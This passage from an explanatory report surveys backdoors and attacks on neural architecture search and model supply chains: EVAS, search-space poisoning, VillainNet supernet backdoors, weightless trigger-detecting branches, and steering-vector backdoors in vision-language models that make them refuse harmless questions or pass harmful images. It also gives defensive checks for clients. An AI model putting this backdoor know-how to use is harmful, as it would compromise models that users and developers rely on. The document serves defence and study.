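A provider could also make the fix during the search, by training candidates for longer before judging them or by reducing the score of skip connections. Pang and colleagues warn that such measures make the search slower and the model less accurate. Extra depth also doesn't protect against every attack. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that an attack that alters a model's weights became easier as the network got deeper.

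### Is the search to blame?

The modified cells are the best causal evidence in the study, but they all derive from one architecture, and replacing a skip connection with a convolution also adds weights. The other evidence is a correlation across 17 networks, and parts of it do not fit the explanation well. ResNet and DenseNet depend on skip connections, yet they were in the less vulnerable group. The searched cells ranged in depth from two to four and had one to four skip connections, yet most had similar backdoor results.

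The randomly drawn architecture is a useful control because it came from the same search space but no search had selected it. Its backdoor result differed from those of the searched networks, which clustered together. Pang and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from what searches select rather than from the parts available to them. One random architecture is only suggestive evidence for this.

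In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) ran a similar control with several random draws, but only for evasion. They used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hand-designed | 93.5–94.8% | 50.1–53.5% | 20.0–26.2% |
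| Five searched | 96.9–97.9% | 51.7–66.1% | 3.2–11.1% |
| Random DARTS cells, average of four runs | 95.6% | – | 14.5% |

Random cells kept about twice as much accuracy under PGD as the DARTS network, which scored 7.1%, but they still did worse than every hand-designed network. The search therefore seems to explain part of the gap, though Devaguptapu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the search space is not the source of the weakness. Differences in training may explain some of the rest, because Devaguptapu's team used pretrained models where they could, while Pang and colleagues trained all their networks the same way.

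The FGSM results count against the smoothness explanation. If the loss is smooth, one large step along the gradient should work nearly as well as ten small ones. But the DARTS network kept 58.5% accuracy against FGSM's single step and only 7.1% against PGD's ten. ResNet-18's accuracy fell much less, from 52.4% to 24.3%.

Results on the larger ImageNet dataset were also mixed, and searched networks were not always easier to attack than hand-designed ones. The hand-designed DenseNet-169 was more robust to PGD than DARTS, but ResNet-18 and VGG16, also hand-designed, were less robust. The most robust network was a version of EfficientNet, a family built by systematically enlarging a searched network. Under PGD, the true class was among its top five predictions for 17.0% of images, compared with 10.5% for DenseNet-169.

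### Later evidence on depth, smoothness and skip connections

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested an entire search space rather than a few well-known networks. They used NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small cells with six connections and five possible operations on each, which gives 15,625 combinations, 6,466 of them distinct. All were trained the same way, so differences in robustness came largely from the architecture.

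Among 408 networks with different architectures but the same number of weights, average accuracy across the adversarial attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. The most robust networks mostly applied convolutions in sequence, which supports the advice to use deeper cells. But a skip connection from the cell's input to its output did no apparent harm if the cell also had convolutions in sequence.

Jung and colleagues found the opposite of what Pang and colleagues would predict about smoothness. Networks whose loss curved less around the input tended to be more robust to small changes, though the relationship weakened for larger ones. A plausible reason is that an attacker on a flat loss surface can easily find the right direction but has to go further to change the answer. Jung and colleagues also describe a search that Mok and colleagues designed to favour a smooth loss in order to make networks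 more robust. These results give a client no reason to treat a smooth loss as a warning sign.

The evidence on skip connections and backdoors is also mixed. Yang and colleagues weakened the skip connections in a ResNet while training it on poisoned data, and the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed. When they weakened some of the skip connections in a finished backdoored model, the ASR often fell faster than clean accuracy. The backdoor in the finished model used the skip connections, but a backdoor could still form when they were weakened during training.

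*BackdoorBench* (2024) compared attacks across several architectures and found that the effect of architecture depends on the attack. BadNets was particularly effective on a version of VGG, which has no skip connections. Three attacks whose triggers vary with the image were generally more effective on networks with skip connections. Removing skip connections is therefore not a dependable defence against backdoors.

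### Searches that reward robustness

If ordinary searches neglect robustness, a provider can add it to the objective. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, scored candidates for mobile devices on adversarial accuracy, clean accuracy and size together. Jung and colleagues found that when one search method chose networks by their accuracy under a weak FGSM attack instead of on clean images, accuracy under PGD rose from 41.2% to 48.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.9%. An attacker can also use NAS. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) uses it to find networks with an exploitable weakness.

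*HERCULES* (2026) lists several methods from this growing field, including one that compares a network's outputs on clean and adversarial images and another that estimates robustness without running any particular attack. It also points to a new benchmark of NAS-Bench-201 networks after adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples as well as clean ones. But the role of architecture is still hard to isolate. *NERO-Net* (2026) notes that many of the studies rely on cell-based search spaces and often use adversarial training, which itself affects robustness.

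These methods mostly address evasion. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts them with work on backdoors, where researchers have instead designed protective modules for networks. A provider that claims its search produces "robust" architectures may therefore not mean robust to backdoors. The client should ask which attacks the provider tested and whether any involved a trigger.

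Pang and colleagues, Devaguptapu and colleagues, and Jung and colleagues all tested convolutional image networks, so it is also unclear how far the original finding extends beyond images or to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A search over transformers could also favour designs that learn quickly if it evaluated candidates early in training. But standard transformers already have skip connections around every layer, so counting those connections would be a poor way to tell a searched design from a hand-made one.

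A client commissioning an image model can ask the provider to train a published hand-designed network on the same data for comparison. In Pang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best searched network was only 0.4 points more accurate than WideResNet, a wider version of ResNet. For a gain that small, the published network is usually the better choice where security matters, since the client can also check it against a public specification. If the searched network is much more accurate, the client can compare the two networks' resistance to evasion by running PGD attacks on them before deciding, but either could still contain a backdoor.

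## Attacks that steer the architecture search

A dishonest provider could deliberately search for a vulnerable architecture, which an ordinary search may return by accident. *The Dark Side of AutoML*, by Pang, Li and colleagues, presented a method for this in 2023 called EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search". Several of them had worked on the 2022 study of searched networks. Other researchers have sabotaged a search so that it returns bad models, or hidden a weight backdoor in a supernet.

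### How EVAS works

In EVAS, the attacker supplies only an architecture. The client trains it from scratch on clean data and can freely inspect the data and the weights. Pang and colleagues consider this realistic because searches are expensive, which gives people a reason to use architectures that others have found.

Once the client's model is running, the attacker sends it images with triggers. A fixed trigger such as the yellow square in *BadNets* would probably fail, because a model trained on clean data has never learned to respond to it. The attacker instead uses a trigger generator, a small neural network that produces a mask and a pattern for each image. The attacker trains it to find changes that push the model towards the target class.

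The attack objective has two parts. The first describes the client's training, which fits the weights $\theta$ to clean data for a given architecture $\alpha$:

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\alpha(x;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

The second describes what the attacker wants from the resulting model:

$$L_{\text{atk}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(x),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(g(x)),\,t)\big]$$

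Here $F$ is the trained model, with architecture $\alpha$ and weights $\theta_\alpha$, $g$ is the trigger generator, and $t$ is the target class. The two terms play the same roles as in TrojanNN, but a TrojanNN attacker can adjust the model's weights, while an EVAS attacker controls only the architecture and the generator. Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator brings $L_{\text{atk}}$ below a set threshold.

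Minimizing this directly would be slow. The attacker would have to train a model and then a generator for every candidate architecture.

### Predicting vulnerability without training

EVAS avoids this work by scoring each architecture before training. The score uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that describes how a network's outputs respond to small training steps. The NTK is $JJ^\top$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

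The eigenvalues of the NTK indicate how fast gradient descent changes different combinations of the outputs. Their ratio is the condition number:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

If the largest eigenvalue is 8 and the smallest is 2, the condition number $\kappa$ is 4, and the slowest combination learns a quarter as fast as the fastest. If they are 100 and 1, it learns a hundredth as fast. A low condition number therefore suggests that a network is easy to train.

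Pang and colleagues apply this to the generator. They connect it to an untrained target network with random weights and take the derivatives of the target's outputs with respect to the generator's weights $\vartheta$:

$$\hat\Theta(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\left[\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}\,\frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}^{\!\top}\right]$$

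The condition number of this matrix is the architecture's score. A low score means a generator should quickly learn to control the target's outputs. The average covers many random settings of $\theta$ because the attacker does not know what the client's final weights will be.

To test the score, the researchers trained 900 randomly chosen architectures on CIFAR-10 and then trained a generator against each. Architectures with low scores tended to have a high attack success rate (ASR), but the score was only weakly related to clean accuracy.

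They also computed the condition number of the target network itself, which measures how easily the client's model trains. It had almost no relation to ASR (Kendall's τ = 0.10, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones). This fits poorly with the 2022 study's explanation that architectures that learn quickly are easier to attack. More accurate architectures also tended to have a lower ASR (τ = −0.39), so in this search space, a search for accuracy would tend to avoid the architectures most vulnerable to attack.

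The search is evolutionary and starts with a pool of 50 random architectures. In each round it draws ten of them, takes the one with the lowest score, swaps one of its operations at random and replaces the oldest member of the pool with the result. Pang and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds.

EVAS searched NATS-Bench, which has the same 15,625 small cells as NAS-Bench-201. It scored up to 4,050 candidates, about a quarter of the space, so an attacker could have scored every cell with about four times the effort. The experiments do not show how well the score would guide a search through a much larger space.

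### Results on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues compared the architecture that EVAS found with ResNet18 and two architectures drawn at random from the search space. They trained each on clean data and then fitted a generator to the trained model. Next, they kept the generator fixed and either fine-tuned the model on clean data or retrained it from scratch.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | ASR on the original model | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after retraining from scratch |
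|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
| ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Random I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Random II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

The 81.5% applies to an attacker who has the exact model that the client uses. The last column covers a client who takes only an architecture. In that case, the attacker trains a private copy of the model, fits the generator to that copy, and then uses the generator against the client's model, which has different weights. Both models were trained on the same dataset, which is plausible if the attacker is the provider but less so if the attacker is a stranger who publishes an architecture online.

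The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100. After retraining from scratch, the ASR was 49.5% for the EVAS architecture and 44.4% for ResNet18, a gap of 5 points compared with 33 on CIFAR-10. The researchers used the architecture they had found on CIFAR-10 for both datasets, so a search on CIFAR-100 might have done better.

The attack became far stronger when the attacker could also poison the client's fine-tuning data. When Pang and colleagues made triggered images 0.01% of that data, ASR rose to about 100% and clean accuracy did not fall. That would be five images if the client fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

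This is the most worrying figure in the paper, but it does not show how much the EVAS architecture contributed. Poisoned examples can plant a weight backdoor in any architecture, and the paper does not give the result of the same poisoning on ResNet18.

### Is EVAS a backdoor?

A generator fitted to an untampered ResNet18 succeeded on 59.7% of images, so the generator evidently does not need a hidden mechanism in the model. It can exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, as adversarial examples do. Unlike PGD, however, a trained generator can produce triggers for new images without further access to the model.

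The effect of EVAS is the difference in ASR between its architecture and an honestly chosen one. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 22 points higher than ResNet18's on the original model and 33 points higher after retraining. The 33-point gap overstates the effect, because ResNet18 had the lowest ASR of the four architectures after retraining. The gap with Random II after retraining was 20 points.

Pang and colleagues present resistance to retraining as a distinctive property of EVAS, but retraining reduced ASR by only 2 points on Random II, compared with 17 on the EVAS architecture. A generator fitted to one model seems to work fairly well on another with the same architecture, whether or not anyone chose that architecture for its weakness. The EVAS triggers also evaded two backdoor detectors, but so did triggers generated for ResNet18 and the random architectures.

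The size of the triggers also matters, because a generator that could repaint most of an image would fool almost any model. The paper shows a few sample images, but its tables do not report how much the triggers change an image, so its success rates are hard to compare with those of other attacks.

EVAS is therefore better understood as an evasion attack made easier by a bad choice of architecture. It still fits the broad definition of an architectural backdoor, since the attacker picks the architecture before delivery and the advantage partly survives retraining. But unlike hand-built architectural backdoors, in which the attacker adds wiring to detect a trigger, EVAS uses only ordinary operations from a public search space and has no known component that a client could find and remove.

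### Could the result be luck?

In an appendix, Pang and colleagues kept the layout of the EVAS cell and tried all 32 combinations of 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 convolutions on five of its connections. The ASR ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%. They suggest that particular combinations create "shortcuts" that recognize trigger patterns, but leave the causal test to future work.

However, the same table, which also appears in the paper's earlier version, *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, suggests that the layout alone does not make a network unusually vulnerable. The 32 variants had an average ASR of 60%, practically the same as ResNet18's, and only two exceeded 70%.

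Chance could explain some of the variation. Two training runs of the same network can give different results, and the highest of 32 results will stand out even if the architectures are equally vulnerable. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars for these variants, so it does not rule out chance.

Chance alone would very rarely produce such a result, however. Excluding the top two, the variants averaged 58% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the top variant's 87.1% is almost six standard deviations above that average. The top variant also seems to be the EVAS architecture itself, since both have a clean accuracy of 94.26%. That architecture had an ASR of 81.5% in the main results, so it apparently scored high twice.

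These two results are probably not independent, since their identical clean accuracy suggests that the researchers trained the model once and fitted two generators to it. If so, refitting the generator alone changed the ASR by more than 5 points, and the model's high vulnerability might still come from one unlucky set of weights. Testing this would require training the leading variants perhaps ten times each and fitting a new generator every time.

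The NTK score is also less reliable for architectures similar to the winner. When Pang and colleagues swapped operations on two of the cell's connections, one variant scored 3.68, almost as low as the winner's 3.48, but had an ASR of only 46.8%. Another scored 20.51 but had a slightly higher ASR, 50.7%. An attacker could use the score to narrow down the candidates but would still have to train and attack the remaining ones to find a good one.

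### Search space poisoning

An attacker can also tamper with the search space, the set of options the search chooses from. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (Wu, Saxena and Jain, 2021) describes an attack that adds useless operations to it. The attacker does not need the client's data or any knowledge of the task.

The attackers targeted Efficient NAS (ENAS), a search that uses a supernet. A small neural network called the controller proposes architectures, measures their validation accuracy with shared weights, and learns through reinforcement learning which operations to propose more often. The attackers added operations such as identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and dropout that erases 90% of the values passing through it. Dropout normally erases a smaller random portion of values during training, as a mild form of regularization.

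A single bad operation is not very effective because the controller learns to avoid it. Wu and colleagues therefore added many copies. At a ratio of 50 bad operations to each good one, a controller that chose at random would pick a bad one 98% of the time:

$$\frac{50}{50 + 1} \approx 98\%$$

On CIFAR-10, the original search produced a network with a test error of 25.3%. Adding 300 copies of the identity operation raised the error to 69.2%, and adding 300 copies of dropout raised it to 82.1%. With six copies, the errors were 27.3% for identity and 34.7% for dropout. Wu and colleagues argue that sharing weights between good and bad operations made it harder for ENAS to judge candidates accurately.

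Anyone who looked at the search space would notice 300 extra entries. The same researchers soon reduced the number to two. *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2021) adds one dropout operation that erases everything and one convolution stretched so widely that it becomes ineffective. Averaged over three runs, the test error rose to 90.0%, which is what random guessing gives on ten classes.

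The two-operation version may work by breaking the training rather than misleading the controller. Saxena and colleagues expected complete dropout to produce zeros or invalid numbers, and the error rose sharply very early in training. In a supernet, an invalid number in a shared weight could corrupt every candidate that uses that weight.

Search space poisoning degrades the model's quality but plants no trigger for the attacker to activate later, so it is sabotage rather than a backdoor. The client can detect a 90% error with the simplest accuracy test. A mild version would be harder to notice, because the increase from 25.3% to 27.3% is small enough to be ordinary variation. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, one small set of added operations even lowered the error to 22.4%. A competitor or a disgruntled employee might be satisfied with making a client's models slightly worse.

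Steering a search through its training data appears to be harder. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) describes attempts to make DARTS choose worse architectures. Subtle changes to the images, with correct labels, did no more damage than random noise. Giving 5–10% of the examples random wrong labels made the resulting architectures worse than those from a random search, but that many wrong labels are easier to find. These attacks also targeted only accuracy. These results suggest that a client should worry more about whoever runs the search than about a data contributor trying to steer it.

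### Backdoors that appear in only part of a supernet

DARTS discards the supernet's weights after the search, but other systems keep them. The Once-for-All (OFA) method trains a supernet so that a client can extract a smaller network, or subnetwork, and use it with its existing weights. A phone maker might extract a different subnetwork for each model of phone. A car might switch between subnetworks while driving, using a slow but accurate one in a storm and a faster one in clear weather.

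Training such a supernet can take more than 1,000 GPU hours, so organizations often share trained ones. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor in a supernet that works in a chosen subnetwork and stays inactive in most others. This is a weight backdoor, and the attacker must be able to alter the supernet's training. The attacker could be a malicious insider, an intruder on the training servers or someone who publishes a backdoored supernet for others to download.

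Ordinary poisoning spreads the backdoor to too many subnetworks for this purpose. When the researchers put a trigger on 10% of the training images for a traffic-sign supernet, almost every subnetwork they sampled had an ASR near 100%. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned images did not confine the backdoor either, because the other subnetworks share many of its weights. A client who tested any of them would have had a good chance of finding the backdoor.

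VillainNet contains the backdoor by training the target and the other subnetworks to behave differently on the same triggered images. In simplified form, the loss for one randomly chosen subnetwork $s$ and the target $s^*$ is

$$\delta(s^*,s)\;\ell(f_s(x'),\,y) + p\;\ell(f_{s^*}(x'),\,t)$$

The first term trains $s$ to ignore the trigger and output the true answer $y$, and the second trains the target to output the attacker's answer $t$. The factor $\delta$ measures how different the two subnetworks are, and $p$ sets the balance. Oygenblik and colleagues tried several measures of difference. One was based on the amount of computation a subnetwork needs, which lets the backdoor spread to subnetworks that need about as much as the target. This helps an attacker who can predict roughly how large a subnetwork the car will use in a storm but not which one.

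The researchers ran 24 trials using two supernets and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The attack success rate (ASR) on the target was between 75.0% and 99.9%. In one CIFAR-10 trial, for example, the smallest subnetwork had an ASR of 99.4%, while a medium one had 10.9% and the largest 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. In two trials the separation failed, and the backdoor also worked in a benchmark subnetwork outside the target, with ASRs of 72.3% and 99.4%.

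A client could occasionally identify the targeted subnetwork from its clean accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 supernet, the targeted medium subnetwork scored 83.5%, below the smallest one at 86.0%. A client who plotted accuracy against size would have noticed the dip. The same attack left almost no such gap on the traffic-sign data.

Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find an affected one, and up to 250 in the hardest case. The supernets they studied can contain up to 10^19 subnetworks, so a defender cannot test them all.

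Even these estimates are optimistic for the defender. A subnetwork counts as detectable if its ASR is unusually high compared with a clean supernet, but a client can measure ASR only with the trigger. In one experiment, 66 of 1,000 sampled subnetworks counted as detectable, although none had an ASR above 8.6%. A client who had to search for an unknown trigger would be unlikely to notice such a small effect.

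The attack has better support than many in this field. In *VillainNet presented at CCS 25*, Oygenblik reports that the conference's artifact reviewers, who check research code, awarded the work a "Results Reproducible" badge.

A client who uses one fixed subnetwork can test that exact subnetwork and ignore the 10^19 others. They can also keep its architecture and retrain it from scratch on clean data. If the system switches between subnetworks, the client can restrict it to a short list, perhaps five or ten, and test each one. This gives up some flexibility, but an application such as a car's sign detector probably does not need the full range.

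### Checks on a search

The easiest precaution is for the client to choose the search space. The client can ask for a full list of operations, including their settings, and allow only those with a known purpose. This would expose 300 copies of the identity operation or a dropout operation that erases everything. Comparing the delivered architecture with the list would not catch EVAS, because its architecture uses only permitted operations.

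Rerunning the search addresses that problem if the client replaces the provider's architecture with the one the new search selects. The client should use trusted search software, since the provider's software could manipulate the second search in the same way.

A rerun is less useful for proving that the provider cheated, because searches vary from run to run and even an honest provider's search may return a different architecture the second time. If the provider hands over the random seed, software version and data, the client should be able to retrace the original search closely. If the provider refuses, the client can only compare accuracy, and the EVAS architecture's 94.26% would look respectable because it was within half a point of the best of the 32 variants.

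Cost will often decide whether a client repeats the search. In Google's example, repeating the 2,000 short trials would cost about $15,000, while one full training run costs about $800. A client who cannot afford a new search could change the delivered architecture slightly and train the result. In Pang and colleagues' appendix, changing the size of any one of the five convolutions in the most vulnerable variant reduced the ASR from 87.1% to between 48% and 60%, even though the altered architectures were open to attack by a new generator. Three of the five changes kept clean accuracy within about 0.1 points of the original or improved it. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and an attacker who expected it could look for an architecture that remains vulnerable after small changes. But it costs little more than the training the client has to do anyway.

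The most useful check is still to compare the searched architecture with a standard one trained on the same data. This would have been enough to reject the EVAS architecture, since ResNet18 was more accurate by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

If the searched architecture is clearly more accurate, the client can compare the two under attack. They would train two copies of each network from different random starting weights, fit a trigger generator to the first copy and measure the generator's ASR on the second. This simulates an attacker who knows only the architecture, without needing the attacker's trigger. The client should repeat the test several times, because a difference of 5 points could come from the generator's training alone. A gap like the 33 points on CIFAR-10, if it persisted across repeats, would be a good reason to reject the architecture.

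## Hidden branches in a delivered architecture

The EVAS architecture contained only ordinary operations, so a client had no suspicious part to find. A dishonest provider can also add such a part deliberately. In 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind, a small branch that checks each image for a trigger and disrupts the network when it finds one. The backdoor still works after the network is retrained from scratch.

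### How the branch works

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, an early image classifier with a pooling layer between its convolutions and its last few layers. The attacker replaces the pooling layer with one that has an extra connection to the original image. This connection runs through a trigger detector, and the new layer adds the detector's output to the pooled features:

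$$h' = h + d(x)$$

Here $h$ is the pooled features, $x$ is the image and $d$ is the detector. On an ordinary image, $d(x)$ is close to zero and has almost no effect. On a triggered image, it is so large that it overwhelms the features, leaving the last layers without meaningful input.

The detector has to read the original image because the attacker cannot predict how the client's training will change the convolutions. Even two training runs on the same data can put the same filter in different positions. A detector connected to a later layer would therefore have no fixed pattern to match.

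It also has to work without learned weights, because the client will reset those. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built theirs from exponentials and pooling, which compute the same thing in every network. The trigger is a 3 × 3 checkerboard. The detector scores how white and how black each pixel is, averages both scores over a 3 × 3 block and multiplies the averages. If the scores were simply 0 or 1, an all-white block would give 1 × 0 = 0, while a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels would give

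$$\frac{5}{9} \times \frac{4}{9} \approx 0.25$$

In the real design, the exponentials make this difference far larger.

Finally, the detector must rarely fire on ordinary images during the client's training. If it fires often, the disturbance adds to the training error, and gradient descent can adjust the trained layers to subtract it. An earlier version detected white blocks, so an unrelated white patch in a photograph could set it off. Small blocks containing both black and white pixels are rarer, although a sharp edge between pure black and pure white should also produce a signal.

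### Disruption without a choice of answer

The first version of the attack let an attacker spoil a prediction but not choose which wrong answer the model gave. The disturbance passes through layers whose final weights the attacker has never seen. Before training, those layers do not distinguish between classes, so nothing in the architecture links the disturbance to a particular class.

A trained model may still respond to the trigger consistently. One face-recognition model classified every triggered image as the actor Will Smith. But the attacker could not have chosen him in advance, and in another experiment the class most often assigned to triggered images changed as the client continued training.

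Some attackers only need to disrupt the model. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, give the example of a driver who regularly uses a private road and wants its licence-plate reader to record any number other than the correct one.

In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a way to choose which class the trigger produces. They connected the disturbance to a single output. After the model was retrained from scratch, it gave the corresponding class for 100% of triggered images, whichever class they had selected. This requires an unusual output layer, which a client can notice more easily.

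### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with two weight backdoors, one made with poisoned data, as in *BadNets*, and the other by editing a finished model's weights by hand. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 if the client uses the delivered model directly.

| Model | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
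| Honest | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The honest model's small drop comes from the checkerboard itself, which covers a corner of a very small picture. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and reported the most successful one. This is fair here because an attacker who trains the model can do the same.

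The attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs, and the client fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data, and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor still worked after 20 passes.

In the last test, the client kept only the architecture, reset all the weights and trained the network on a new task, recognizing 12 celebrities, whereas the attacker had trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger had no more effect on the models with weight backdoors than on a model without a backdoor, but it still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. Bober-Irizar and colleagues again trained each model 50 times, but this time they reported the whole spread of results, so the outcome does not depend on one lucky run.

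The architectural backdoor also lowered the face model's accuracy on ordinary images. A client who had trained a standard network on the same faces might have noticed the gap, but would have had no particular reason to attribute it to a backdoor.

### Any trigger, with no loss of accuracy

Langford and colleagues removed most of these weaknesses. They assembled the detector from logic gates, which they made out of ordinary network operations that have no weights. Logic gates can be combined into any yes-or-no test, so the attacker is no longer limited to a checkerboard. One of their constructions is

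$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\big(1 - d(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network without the hidden branch, and the detector $d(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever weights $f$ has. Otherwise $f^*$ and $f$ are identical, so the branch does not affect training. Training on triggered examples would not remove the backdoor either, because an output multiplied by zero passes no gradient back to the weights.

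When researchers trained honest and backdoored models from the same random seed, the weights were identical, bit for bit. A clean-accuracy test therefore cannot detect a perfect version of this backdoor, even if the client has an honest model for comparison.

Langford and colleagues then classified architectural backdoors into 12 types by how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels and whether the attacker can choose the answer. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, all 12 had a 100% attack success rate and did not reduce clean accuracy. Eleven made the model 3.5% to 8% slower, which few clients would notice. The other took more than 100 times as long to run. These experiments used the checkerboard again, so the claim about arbitrary triggers is supported mainly by the mathematics.

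The signal's route affects how easily a client can find the backdoor. A separate path bypasses the normal network and rejoins it later, as in the 2022 design. A shared path carries the signal inside the ordinary features. An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the network several times, with a partial detector at each stage. Langford and colleagues expect this last type to be very hard to detect.

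An attacker can also add a perfect detector to a model that someone else has already trained, because the detector leaves ordinary predictions unchanged. An honestly trained model can therefore still contain a backdoor when it is delivered.

### Steering a vision-language model

By July 2026, researchers had applied the idea to vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that few developers can afford to train such a model, so most download a finished one and the code that defines it. A dishonest publisher can add a branch to that code.

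The trigger is a word or character in the text. When the branch detects it, it adds a fixed list of numbers $s$, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values at one layer:

$$h' = h + T(x)\,s$$

$T(x)$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker calculates $s$ from the finished model as the difference between its average internal values on two sets of inputs, such as questions it refuses and questions it answers. With these sets, adding $s$ pushes the model towards refusal.

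| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless questions | The word "image" | 98.7–100% of triggered questions refused |
| Call harmful images harmless | The word "image" | 100% success |
| Identify other cars as BMWs | The word "car" | Nearly 100% success |
| Add nudity to generated pictures | A Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" | With ordinary photo captions as prompts, nudity rose from 0.8% to 90.5% of pictures on FLUX-1, and from 0.3% to 19.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
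| Show women instead of men in image search | A gendered word | The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1% |

In the question-answering tests, accuracy without the trigger did not change. The cruder search attack, when active, reduced the share of queries with the correct picture ranked first from 34.8% to 11.7%.

Some of these triggers are too common for a real attack. A client who asked a few questions about "this image" would soon notice the refusals. The lookalike letter is more realistic, because a person is unlikely to type it by accident or spot it on the screen.

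A steering attacker can choose the outcome because they know the model's weights, but relying on those weights probably makes the attack less durable than the earlier ones. If a client retrained the model from scratch, the detector would still work, but the steering vector would no longer correspond to refusal or to BMWs. However, few clients could afford to retrain such a model, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the detector intact.

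Besides changing the attacker's own result, hidden branches can leak data between users whose requests a server processes together, as *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes.

### Can a reviewer spot the branch?

Langford and colleagues asked 11 people from a university computer science department, mostly students, to look for backdoors in network code. Participants examined backdoored networks 30 times, for two minutes each time, and found the backdoor in 11 of those reviews, or 37%. Childress and colleagues cite this figure but describe the participants as professional reviewers.

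The reviewers knew that the code might contain a backdoor, and they suspected harmless parts in 10 of 25 reviews of clean networks. A warning from such a reviewer would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor. Reviewers found the backdoor in EfficientNetV2 in four of five attempts, but the one in GoogLeNet in only one of eight.

Briglia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 participants: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Without being told about backdoors, each participant received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred.

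Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL code and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP code, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. With so few people, the preference could be chance, since 14 coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. Nobody raised a security concern, which is a clearer result than the preference.

The researchers then warned the participants that a backdoor might be present, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One person found the mechanism in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people pointed to harmless code instead.

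A professional audit would allow more time. But these reviewers received only the relevant files and a clean version of each, which a real client may not have. The backdoor took up about 1–1.5% of the code, and a diff tool would have immediately narrowed the search to those lines.

Language models might help with reviewing. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave six backdoored networks to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing, while Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors but also flagged harmless parts. Both models are long out of date, so this test is a poor guide to what current models could find.

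### Inspecting the graph

The client should inspect the computation graph, which lists every operation in the model and how the operations connect. Architectural backdoors are usually made of operations without weights, which an ordinary list of the model's layers can omit. Published advice from Bober-Irizar, Langford, Childress and their colleagues supports the following procedure.

1. Obtain the graph of the exact file that will run. ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, is a common choice. Langford and colleagues recommend checking after the software has finished optimizing the model. The viewing tool matters too, because one popular tool, torchviz, draws only the parts that have weights.
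2. Compare the graph with a reference from a source other than the provider, such as the published definition of the network. Exporting both with the same version of the same tool avoids many harmless differences. Some will remain, since even the ResNet18 in PyTorch's own library differs slightly from the original design.
3. Follow the raw input. In a standard image classifier it goes only to the first layer, so a connection from the image to a late layer needs an explanation.
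4. Look for operators that nobody can explain, especially long chains without learned weights, and for output layers that treat one class differently from the rest.
5. Remove or replace any suspect branch, then test the model again.

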